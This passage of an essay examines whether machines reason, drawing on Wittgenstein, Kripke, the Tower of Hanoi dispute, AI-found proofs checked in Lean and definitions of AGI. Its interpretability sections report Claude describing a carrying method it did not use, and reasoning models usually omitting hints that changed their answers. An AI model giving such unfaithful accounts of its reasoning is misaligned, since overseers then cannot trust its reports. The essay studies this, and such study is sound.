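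If responding to reasons means changing one's conclusions appropriately when the reasons change, we can test whether a machine does this by changing the reasons. Some philosophers require more, for instance that the reasoner consciously sees the reason as supporting the conclusion. That requirement would make it harder to know whether a machine reasons, but it wouldn't limit which problems the machine can solve.

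### What the Tortoise refused to do

Even strict deduction includes something that is not one more written rule. This is the lesson that philosophers usually draw from Carroll's puzzle about the Tortoise, which Hofstadter borrowed. In the original story, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), there are three statements to begin with:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
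- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles adds C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and then D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". By the end of the story his notebook holds about a thousand steps, with millions to come.

Achilles treats a rule of inference as though it were another premise. A reasoner accepts premises and applies rules of inference to what it has accepted. Likewise, the pq-system's one rule, which lengthens two rows of hyphens, is not itself a string of the system. If we deleted the rule and added a million new strings as axioms, we could not derive anything further from them.

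In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle concluded that knowing how to reason is not a matter of knowing more facts. A pupil may understand an argument's premises and conclusion without seeing that the conclusion follows from the premises. Teaching the pupil another fact won't necessarily help.

People eventually run out of justifications for their reasoning, because each justification needs another. The common complaint that computers' statements rest only on mechanical operations, which no statement justifies, therefore describes a limit that people share.

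### Following a rule and fitting one

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The teacher asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" and infinitely many other rules.

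Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus":

- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you always meant quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Your past answers fit both plus and quus. You might reply that you meant "count the two heaps together", but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". You might reply that you are disposed to answer 125, but a disposition to give an answer doesn't make it correct, since people are also disposed to make certain mistakes.

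Kripke concluded that no fact about an individual determines what they mean by "plus", and that we say someone means addition when their answers agree with those of their community. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but the puzzle is as serious for people as for machines. Kripke argued that pointing to a machine's program doesn't solve the puzzle, because a machine can break down, and we can call something a breakdown only if we have already decided what the machine should be computing.

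A less ambitious distinction, between following a rule and fitting one, is enough here. A reasoner *follows* a rule if some grasp of the rule helps to produce its behaviour and it treats departures from the rule as mistakes. Something merely *fits* a rule if its behaviour matches the rule without meeting those conditions. A chess player who moves a bishop sideways will take the move back when somebody points it out. A planet fits the equation for its motion far more exactly than most people fit the rules they follow, but it does nothing comparable to correcting a mistake.

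### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text by repeating four steps:

1. A program cuts the text so far into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them.
2. The model passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, every list takes in information from the lists for earlier tokens, and takes in more from those that match it better. The layer then multiplies the list by stored numbers, shrinks most of the negative results, and multiplies again.
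3. The model uses the last list to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. The program picks a token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and returns to step 1.

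The stored numbers are the model's *weights*. During training, a program gradually adjusts them so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in a vast collection of text. In later training, it adjusts them to favour answers that people or checking programs rate highly. The weights usually stay the same while people use the model.

Apart from the random choice in step 4, a model with fixed weights follows a fixed program. But no step checks whether a sentence follows logically from the ones before it. After "All cats are mammals. Tom is a mammal. So Tom is", a well-trained model gives the invalid conclusion "a cat" a low probability, but the formula in step 3 can't give it zero, because a power of *e* is always positive. Unless the program discards unlikely tokens, as many do, the model could print any text. A formal system whose theorems included everything the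 model might print would therefore include "0 = 1" and every other sentence as theorems.

This doesn't show that the model never reasons validly. A pocket calculator also performs only fixed operations, and it gets sums right. To find out what method a model uses for a given task, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

Since 2024, companies have also trained *reasoning models*, which learn to write out long working before they answer. Each line of working becomes part of the model's input, so a later line can use an earlier result or reject it.

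### How one model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of parts called *features*, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others. When the model completed "36+59=", two sets of features worked side by side:

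- One set estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92.
- The other handled only the last digits. One of its features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favoured answers ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

The researchers also asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method in school, but the tracing showed nothing like it. The model had presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but it had to find its own way of doing them. In the terms above, its answer fitted the carrying rule and its explanation described the rule, but it wasn't following it.

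The model had not simply memorised this sum either. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a journal citation whose year of publication depends on the volume number. The evidence is limited because the features belong to a substitute that only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

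People also misreport how they reach conclusions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. No shopper mentioned position when asked to explain the choice.

A model that writes out the carrying method line by line before it answers can partly follow the written rule, but its working may still leave out something that influenced the answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

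### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported a test of how well reasoning models carry out long procedures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *n* disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
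| Checker Jumping | swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line with one gap | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | depends on the boat |
| Blocks World | rearrange *n* stacked blocks into a given pattern | roughly proportional to *n* |

Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's score fell to zero, and near that size the reasoning models' written reasoning got shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255.

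The Tower of Hanoi has a very short recipe. To move *n* disks to the third peg, move the top *n* − 1 to the second peg, move the largest to the third, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each move of *n* − 1 disks uses the same recipe. Shojaee and colleagues put a full solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Their scores still collapsed at about the same number of disks as before.

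Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, with Claude Opus doing most of the writing. His objections were:

- **Impossible puzzles.** Some of the River Crossing cases had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and these have no solution. The test counted them as failures anyway.
- **Length.** A move takes about ten tokens to write, and the models had at most 64,000 tokens, so nobody could expect a full list for more than 12 disks. Some models also cut the list short on purpose. One wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
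- **Format.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy. Running such a program prints 32,767 moves. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.
- **Instructions.** The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, though the simulator would have accepted either.

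The first objection is right for the cases it covers. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four or more can take any number. Shojaee and colleagues later limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

The objection about length is weaker. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, well below the limit. Lawsen thought that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, but ordinary mistakes may explain more. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would write a perfect list of moves for five disks 73% of the time, for eight disks 8% of the time, and for ten disks about once in 28,000 attempts. A small, steady error rate therefore produces what looks like a sudden collapse. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (June 2026) used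 this kind of compounding error to help explain which of the same four puzzles a model can learn.

Slips alone can't explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that this was because the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossings. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models solved River Crossings with more than 100 pairs once the tests included only solvable cases, though they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

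The results are awkward for the view that a computer is too tightly bound by rules to reason, because these models were given the rules and failed to follow them consistently, although a program of a few lines solves the same puzzle without error. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without checking would probably make mistakes too. AI systems now routinely write and run code, so the length of the list no longer limits them, and a test that forbids code mostly measures how reliably a model can write out the steps of a procedure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but sixteen months later newer models were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for years.

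### A new construction for Unique Games

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose every guest at a party has to wear one of several colours. For some pairs of guests, a rule matches each colour for one with exactly one colour for the other, such as "if Ann wears red, Bob wears blue; if Ann wears green, Bob wears red". If the guests can satisfy all the rules, it is easy to find out how by trying each colour for Ann, because her colour forces everyone else's. But if they can satisfy at most 99% of the rules, this method can fail, because any rule you follow might be one that has to be broken. The theorem is that, with enough colours, it is *NP-hard* even to distinguish parties where nearly all the rules can hold from parties where hardly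 any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions we can check quickly, such as giant sudokus. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a proof assistant, but at first no human understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

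A *code* here is a way of writing a small piece of information at great length, so that someone can check the whole by reading only a few symbols. The well-known *long code* records a colour as the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about it. With three colours there are eight such questions, including "is it red?" and "is it red or blue?". A noise test picks two questions that are almost the same and checks that the answers agree. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the long code nor a more compact version known as the short code, and called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written and its citations often irrelevant, but still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

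Her remark bears on the claim that a program can only recombine what its design provides. The code can be defined in Lean's language, so in one sense it was always available, but so was every other code that mathematicians have invented. The results are also hard to explain as repetition of what people had already written. One of the October papers shows how to carry out any quantum operation efficiently given a suitable oracle, which, according to Aaronson, is the opposite of what most experts expected. Another example concerns the time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which grows roughly as *n* to some power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible power was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4.

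### A proof that experts soon understood

The other conjecture concerns quantum computers. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits after exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, so the question becomes one about polynomials. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates it with an example on four bits:

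*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in *f* when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ have 0.02 each. An ordinary computer simulating the quantum one should therefore read *x*₄ first, and that bit alone is enough to predict the likely answer. If *x*₄ is 1, *f* is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the quantum computer probably answers "yes". If it is 0, *f* is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the answer is probably "no".

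With thousands of bits, this works only if some bit always has a reasonable influence. The conjecture was that one does, however many bits there are, unless the polynomial hardly varies. It also said that this bit's influence shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the polynomial's degree, which is at most twice the number of looks. If the conjecture holds, the computer can keep reading the most influential bit until the polynomial is nearly constant.

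The startup Physical Superintelligence ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system, and on the third day had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It passed verification in Lean. The proof draws on ideas from earlier mathematicians, and four experts who had proved a special case in August began reading it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, organised it into four main steps and related each to existing work, using public Anthropic models to help them understand it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he didn't yet understand the proof, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts did understand it.

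### What Lean adds, and what it leaves open

In these cases a formal system is a tool for checking proofs. The model can guess, make mistakes and contradict itself, but Lean accepts only what follows from its axioms. The finished proof lies inside one formal system, but the model did not find it by working through that system's theorems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is far too little to try every text of even twenty symbols. Feferman cited the way mathematicians find proofs as evidence that minds don't work mechanically. They use rough reasoning and inspiration first and check the proof afterwards, and machines now find proofs in much the same way.

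Without formal checking, errors can get through. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a misplaced minus sign, and that about 42% of the papers had Lean versions at the time. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

Lean also can't determine whether the statement it has checked is the one people care about. The pq-system's strings were true sums or false products depending on how we read `p`, and people must likewise interpret a statement in Lean. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that this judgment "needs human experts to read the Lean code". He had heard that some of the October formalizations prove less than the papers claim.

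In November, a committee of physicists checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists as rigorous mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was the right one. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

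A person can't prove that a Lean statement matches an English one, because English has no fixed axioms to prove it from. They read both and give reasons, and other readers may find mistakes. A language model can do the same, so a critic can't conclude from the need for this comparison that meaning must come from people. The question is how reliably the model does it.

### Nobody built in self-reference

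Hofstadter and Penrose disagreed about whether machines could think, but both thought self-reference was central to the question. Hofstadter expected intelligence to come from "strange loops", in which a system refers back to itself.

Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that nobody had needed to build self-reference into the network layers, hardware or training process of the AI systems that now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks. Companies do add instructions that tell a model its name and role, but he doesn't think intelligent behaviour needs these. Models can discuss themselves because they can discuss almost anything. He compared this to the way computers can run programs on those programs' own text, although no engineer had to add that ability. He also noted that the famous uses of self-reference in logic prove that something can't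 be done, and that builders don't need them.

A defender of Hofstadter can reply that he never asked engineers to install a loop, and that one may have emerged on its own. Aaronson doubts that anyone who hadn't read Hofstadter's book would find this a useful description. Alexis Hunt, commenting on Aaronson's post, raised a better objection. The self-reference that matters for intelligence may be the ability to examine one's own thinking, and it is hard to tell whether a model is doing this or making up a plausible story. In the addition study, the model made up a story. A system can therefore talk fluently about itself without knowing how it works, and so can people, as the stocking shoppers did.

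### Judging new axioms

Everything Lean certifies follows from its fixed axioms and rules, which are somewhat stronger than the standard axioms of set theory. The 2026 proofs therefore can't show whether an AI system can judge a principle that no accepted system proves, which is the ability Nagel and Newman credited to human mathematicians.

The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that the standard axioms can't refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either. Anyone who wants an answer has to adopt a further axiom, and can't prove that axiom from the old ones. Gödel suggested that mathematicians might instead weigh reasons for accepting an axiom based on its consequences, such as whether it shortens many known proofs and settles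 open questions.

A language model can already write a competent essay for or against any well-known candidate axiom, but its training text is full of such essays. To tell whether it was judging an axiom or repeating what it had read, we would need an axiom that nobody had yet argued about, or a model whose training stopped before the argument began. The answer would also be hard to grade, because mathematicians have disagreed about some candidates for decades.

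The Yang–Mills case is the closest thing to evidence, because deciding which formal statement captures a physical theory also takes judgement that a proof can't provide. In that case, the construction held up better than the first claim about what it achieved.

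## What counts as generally intelligent

People can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, where it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when software kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Nobody disputed these scores, but *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

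In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used rival definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance and failed under three other kinds. The result was inconclusive under one based on economic value. One person did all the scoring, but the results differ mainly because the definitions measure different things.

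### Turing's game

Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing later restated the question for a computer playing against a man. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

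People often use Turing's imitation game as a definition of general intelligence because the interrogator can ask about almost any subject, though Turing did not offer it as one. He allowed only digital computers to play as machines, so every machine in the game is bound by its program. Anyone who accepts the test therefore can't count a fixed program against a machine.

Turing's imitation game measures resemblance to people, and he saw that this could be unfair. A machine might think well but fail because it thinks quite unlike a person, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. The result also depends on the judge. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) mention a judge who mistook a person for a machine, believing that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

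### A score averaged over environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't favour human habits. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a program can describe. The other symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
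- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. No environment ever pays out more than 1 in total.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess. An expected reward of 0.9 adds about 0.0009 to an agent's score if the environment has a 10-bit description, but less than a millionth if the description is 20 bits long.

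Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. They think a trivial learner would score higher, such as one that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

The formula scores an agent only on how well it succeeds, not on how it works inside. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of ready-made answers. So a machine isn't disqualified for being bound by its program. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, and no program can compute what AIXI would do. But the definition sets no minimum score, so a machine can fall short of AIXI and still be intelligent. Putnam's limit on prediction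 lowers a learner's score very little. If the environment that defeats the learner takes a thousand bits to describe, failing there lowers its score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Human beings also have a score, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in very simple environments and might do surprisingly badly in others, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They knew of no proven upper limit on the score of any feasible machine, but they noted that if someone proved one and people scored above it, people would have to contain something uncomputable, as Penrose argued.

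Two objections to the formula are serious. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that the score depends on which universal computer we use to measure description length, and that environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer determine almost all of it. Legg and Hutter accepted the first point and hoped that the choice among simple computers would matter little for highly intelligent machines. The second follows from their deliberate preference for simple environments, but it means that an agent could fail at everything people find interesting and lose hardly any of its score.

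### Learning fast or performing well

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, because children learn quickly but adults can do more. Definitions of general intelligence differ over which of these counts.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If one player reaches a given standard at a new board game after twenty games and another reaches it after twenty million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

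Chollet's ARC puzzles put this into practice. Each shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. A high score is evidence of efficient learning only if we know how much experience the system already had, and a model trained on much of the web starts with a great deal. The gap between Astra's two scores also raises the question of what the system under test includes, since a person who had to forget their reasoning between moves would do worse too.

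Other definitions are based on what a system can do. In 2024, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. At the top level, it outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated the leading language models of the time as Emerging, and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

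The word "skilled" makes this standard harder to meet than it looks. The median translator or accountant is better at their job than most people would be. Hardly anyone would reach the median in both professions, let alone most, so one person would usually fail to be a Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no single human does.

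Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoided this problem by comparing a machine with one person. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities, based on a long-established theory of human intelligence tests, and give each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
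- reasoning about new problems
- working memory, storing long-term memories, and retrieving them
- vision, hearing and speed

A total score of 100% counts as AGI. The score excludes physical skills and the combined expertise of all educated people. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later.

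*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as one that scored 90% on each ability. This is a fair criticism of partial scores as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect the definition, because a score of 100% requires every ability.

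### Explaining anything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects both kinds of measure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. On this view a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, much as a computer either can or can't run every program. Limits of memory and speed don't matter in principle, because people can add to both with paper and machines.

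This definition is the most favourable to critics who think that machines can't form new concepts. A reasoner with a permanently limited stock of concepts could not explain anything beyond them, so it would not count as generally intelligent. Deutsch nevertheless believes that artificial general intelligence is possible. He argues that the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thinks that nobody yet understands creativity well enough to write the program.

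Gödel's theorem also would not prevent a machine from being a universal explainer. The theorem concerns what a system can prove, and we can often explain why a proof is impossible. Anyone who follows the reasoning about the program G can explain why a sound M never settles whether G halts.

The weak point is the claim that people are universal, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. Deutsch argues that believing otherwise is like believing in the supernatural. But an explanation might be too long for any human to follow, even with help, and thinking so doesn't require belief in the supernatural. No finite series of successes could show that a person or a machine can explain everything.

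### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent figures in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people seem general only to themselves, and gave chess as evidence that they are specialised, because human memory is too small for the search the game requires.

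Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said the human brain is an approximate Turing machine, meaning a universal computer, so its architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

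In February, LeCun and three co-authors set out their side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The arithmetic supports their claim that people would fail at nearly all possible questions. The grid that held the figure 8 earlier has 35 cells, so it can show about 34 billion different black-and-white pictures. A yes-or-no question about these pictures amounts to a list of 34 billion answers, one for each picture. Most such lists have no pattern, and nobody could memorize even one of them or would have any reason to. But "Is this an 8?" is also one of the questions, and it has a short description. Hassabis can accept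 their claim and still think that people are good at an impressive share of the questions that have some structure.

Hassabis's own claim is either too strong or too weak, depending on what "data" means. If it means examples, the claim is too strong, because Putnam's limit implies that no computable learner can learn every computable pattern, and Hassabis treats the brain as computable. If the data can include full instructions for the task, the claim is too weak. A person with unlimited paper and patience can then carry out any program, as Turing's clerk does, but so can an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory. Universality in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish general intelligence from machines that nobody calls intelligent.

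The two men disagreed less about the machines themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, about eight months before Astra, both said language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and to fill gaps where people are incapable. If they are right that nothing is truly general, then people aren't either, and the argument against thinking machines depends on people having a general intelligence that machines lack.

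### A standard that no accurate, trusted system can meet

Some definitions do rule machines out. The theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level, depends on exact meanings for these three words:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know". If it makes random choices, no possible outcome may be a false claim.
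- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, good experience of it, or bad reasons.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it.

A system's accuracy is separate from its users' trust, since people can trust a system that makes mistakes and may have no reason to trust an accurate one.

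The simple program from the start of the subject, which asks the system A about itself and does the opposite, works if A always answers in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version for a system that tosses coins or sometimes thinks forever. Call it J. It receives a program P and a text T:

1. J checks whether T is a complete record of A examining P and reaching the verdict that P is well-behaved, meaning that P halts on every input. If T isn't such a record, J stops.
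2. If T is such a record, J runs P on the pair (P, T). When P finishes, J prints "Not" followed by whatever P printed.

Suppose A is accurate. Then J always halts. Checking a finite record takes finite time, and J runs P only when A really has judged P to be well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P halts.

Now suppose A could also reach the verdict that J is well-behaved, and let R be the record of A doing so. Because the record is genuine, J responds to the input (J, R) by running J on (J, R) and putting "Not" in front of the result. J's output would then have to equal itself with "Not" added at the front, which is impossible. So A never gives the correct verdict on J.

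People who trust A can use the first half of this proof to conclude that J always halts, so A is not human-level.

One extension of the result uses a program that stops as soon as A predicts that it won't stop within, say, a trillion steps. If A is accurate, it can't make this prediction until it has run for nearly a trillion steps, though people who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within that limit. The same method works for other properties of what programs do, including whether a program ever does something harmful.

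### Does it help to be only roughly right?

Engineers might settle for a calibrated system. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system *calibrated* if the probability that it gives an answer is within 0.25 of the probability that the answer is true. For example, if it says "halts" 60% of the time when asked about a program, the program must halt with a probability between 35% and 85%. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

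Their program for this case runs A on the program's own text again and again and compares how often A says "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It continues until it is 99% sure which happens more often. If A says "halts" more than half the time, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. There are four possibilities:

- **A says "halts" more than half the time.** The program almost always loops, so A is wrong by more than 0.49.
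- **A says it exactly half the time.** The comparison hardly ever ends, so the program halts at most 10% of the time, and A is wrong by at least 0.4.
- **A says it less than half the time, but sometimes.** The program halts at least 99% of the time, so A is again wrong by more than 0.49.
- **A never says it.** The program halts at least 99% of the time.

Only the last is compatible with calibration, so A never gives the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always say "don't know". Strictly, their tolerance of 0.25 would also let A say "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, but that doesn't help A.

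Calibration usually means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance, and one bad forecast makes little difference. Panigrahy and Sharan require a good match for every program separately, so a poor match on one program is enough for a system to fail.

### Would a person or a team pass?

A system also fails the main theorem's "human-level" standard if it misses even once. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this standard with a comparison to chess. If most players could solve certain positions and a supposedly human-level system couldn't, we would say the system lacked something.

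Unlike a chess position, J is built out of the system being tested, A. Another AI system that assumes A is accurate can give the same short proof that J halts, so the theorem describes a difference between a system and its observers, which may also be machines. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a new version of A that could handle J would have its own version of J that it could not handle. The same is true of the observing system. If the standard were solving 99.9% of the problems that people have solved, the theorem would not apply, since J need not be among them.

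No individual person meets the standard. When Andrew Wiles finished his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, he proved that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. Almost nobody else could have done so, and Wiles has surely failed to solve problems that other people have solved. If the laws governing a person's brain are computable, there is also a version of J that the person could not solve but colleagues who trusted them could, as with McCullough's subject and the lights.

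A team does better only if it includes everyone. Humanity as a whole is human-level by definition, because any solution a human has found, humanity has found too. If humanity is a single computable system, the theorem implies that it can't be accurate and also have members who trust it to be accurate. If some members reasoned from that trust to the conclusion that humanity's own J always halts, that would be one of humanity's verdicts, and J would make it false.

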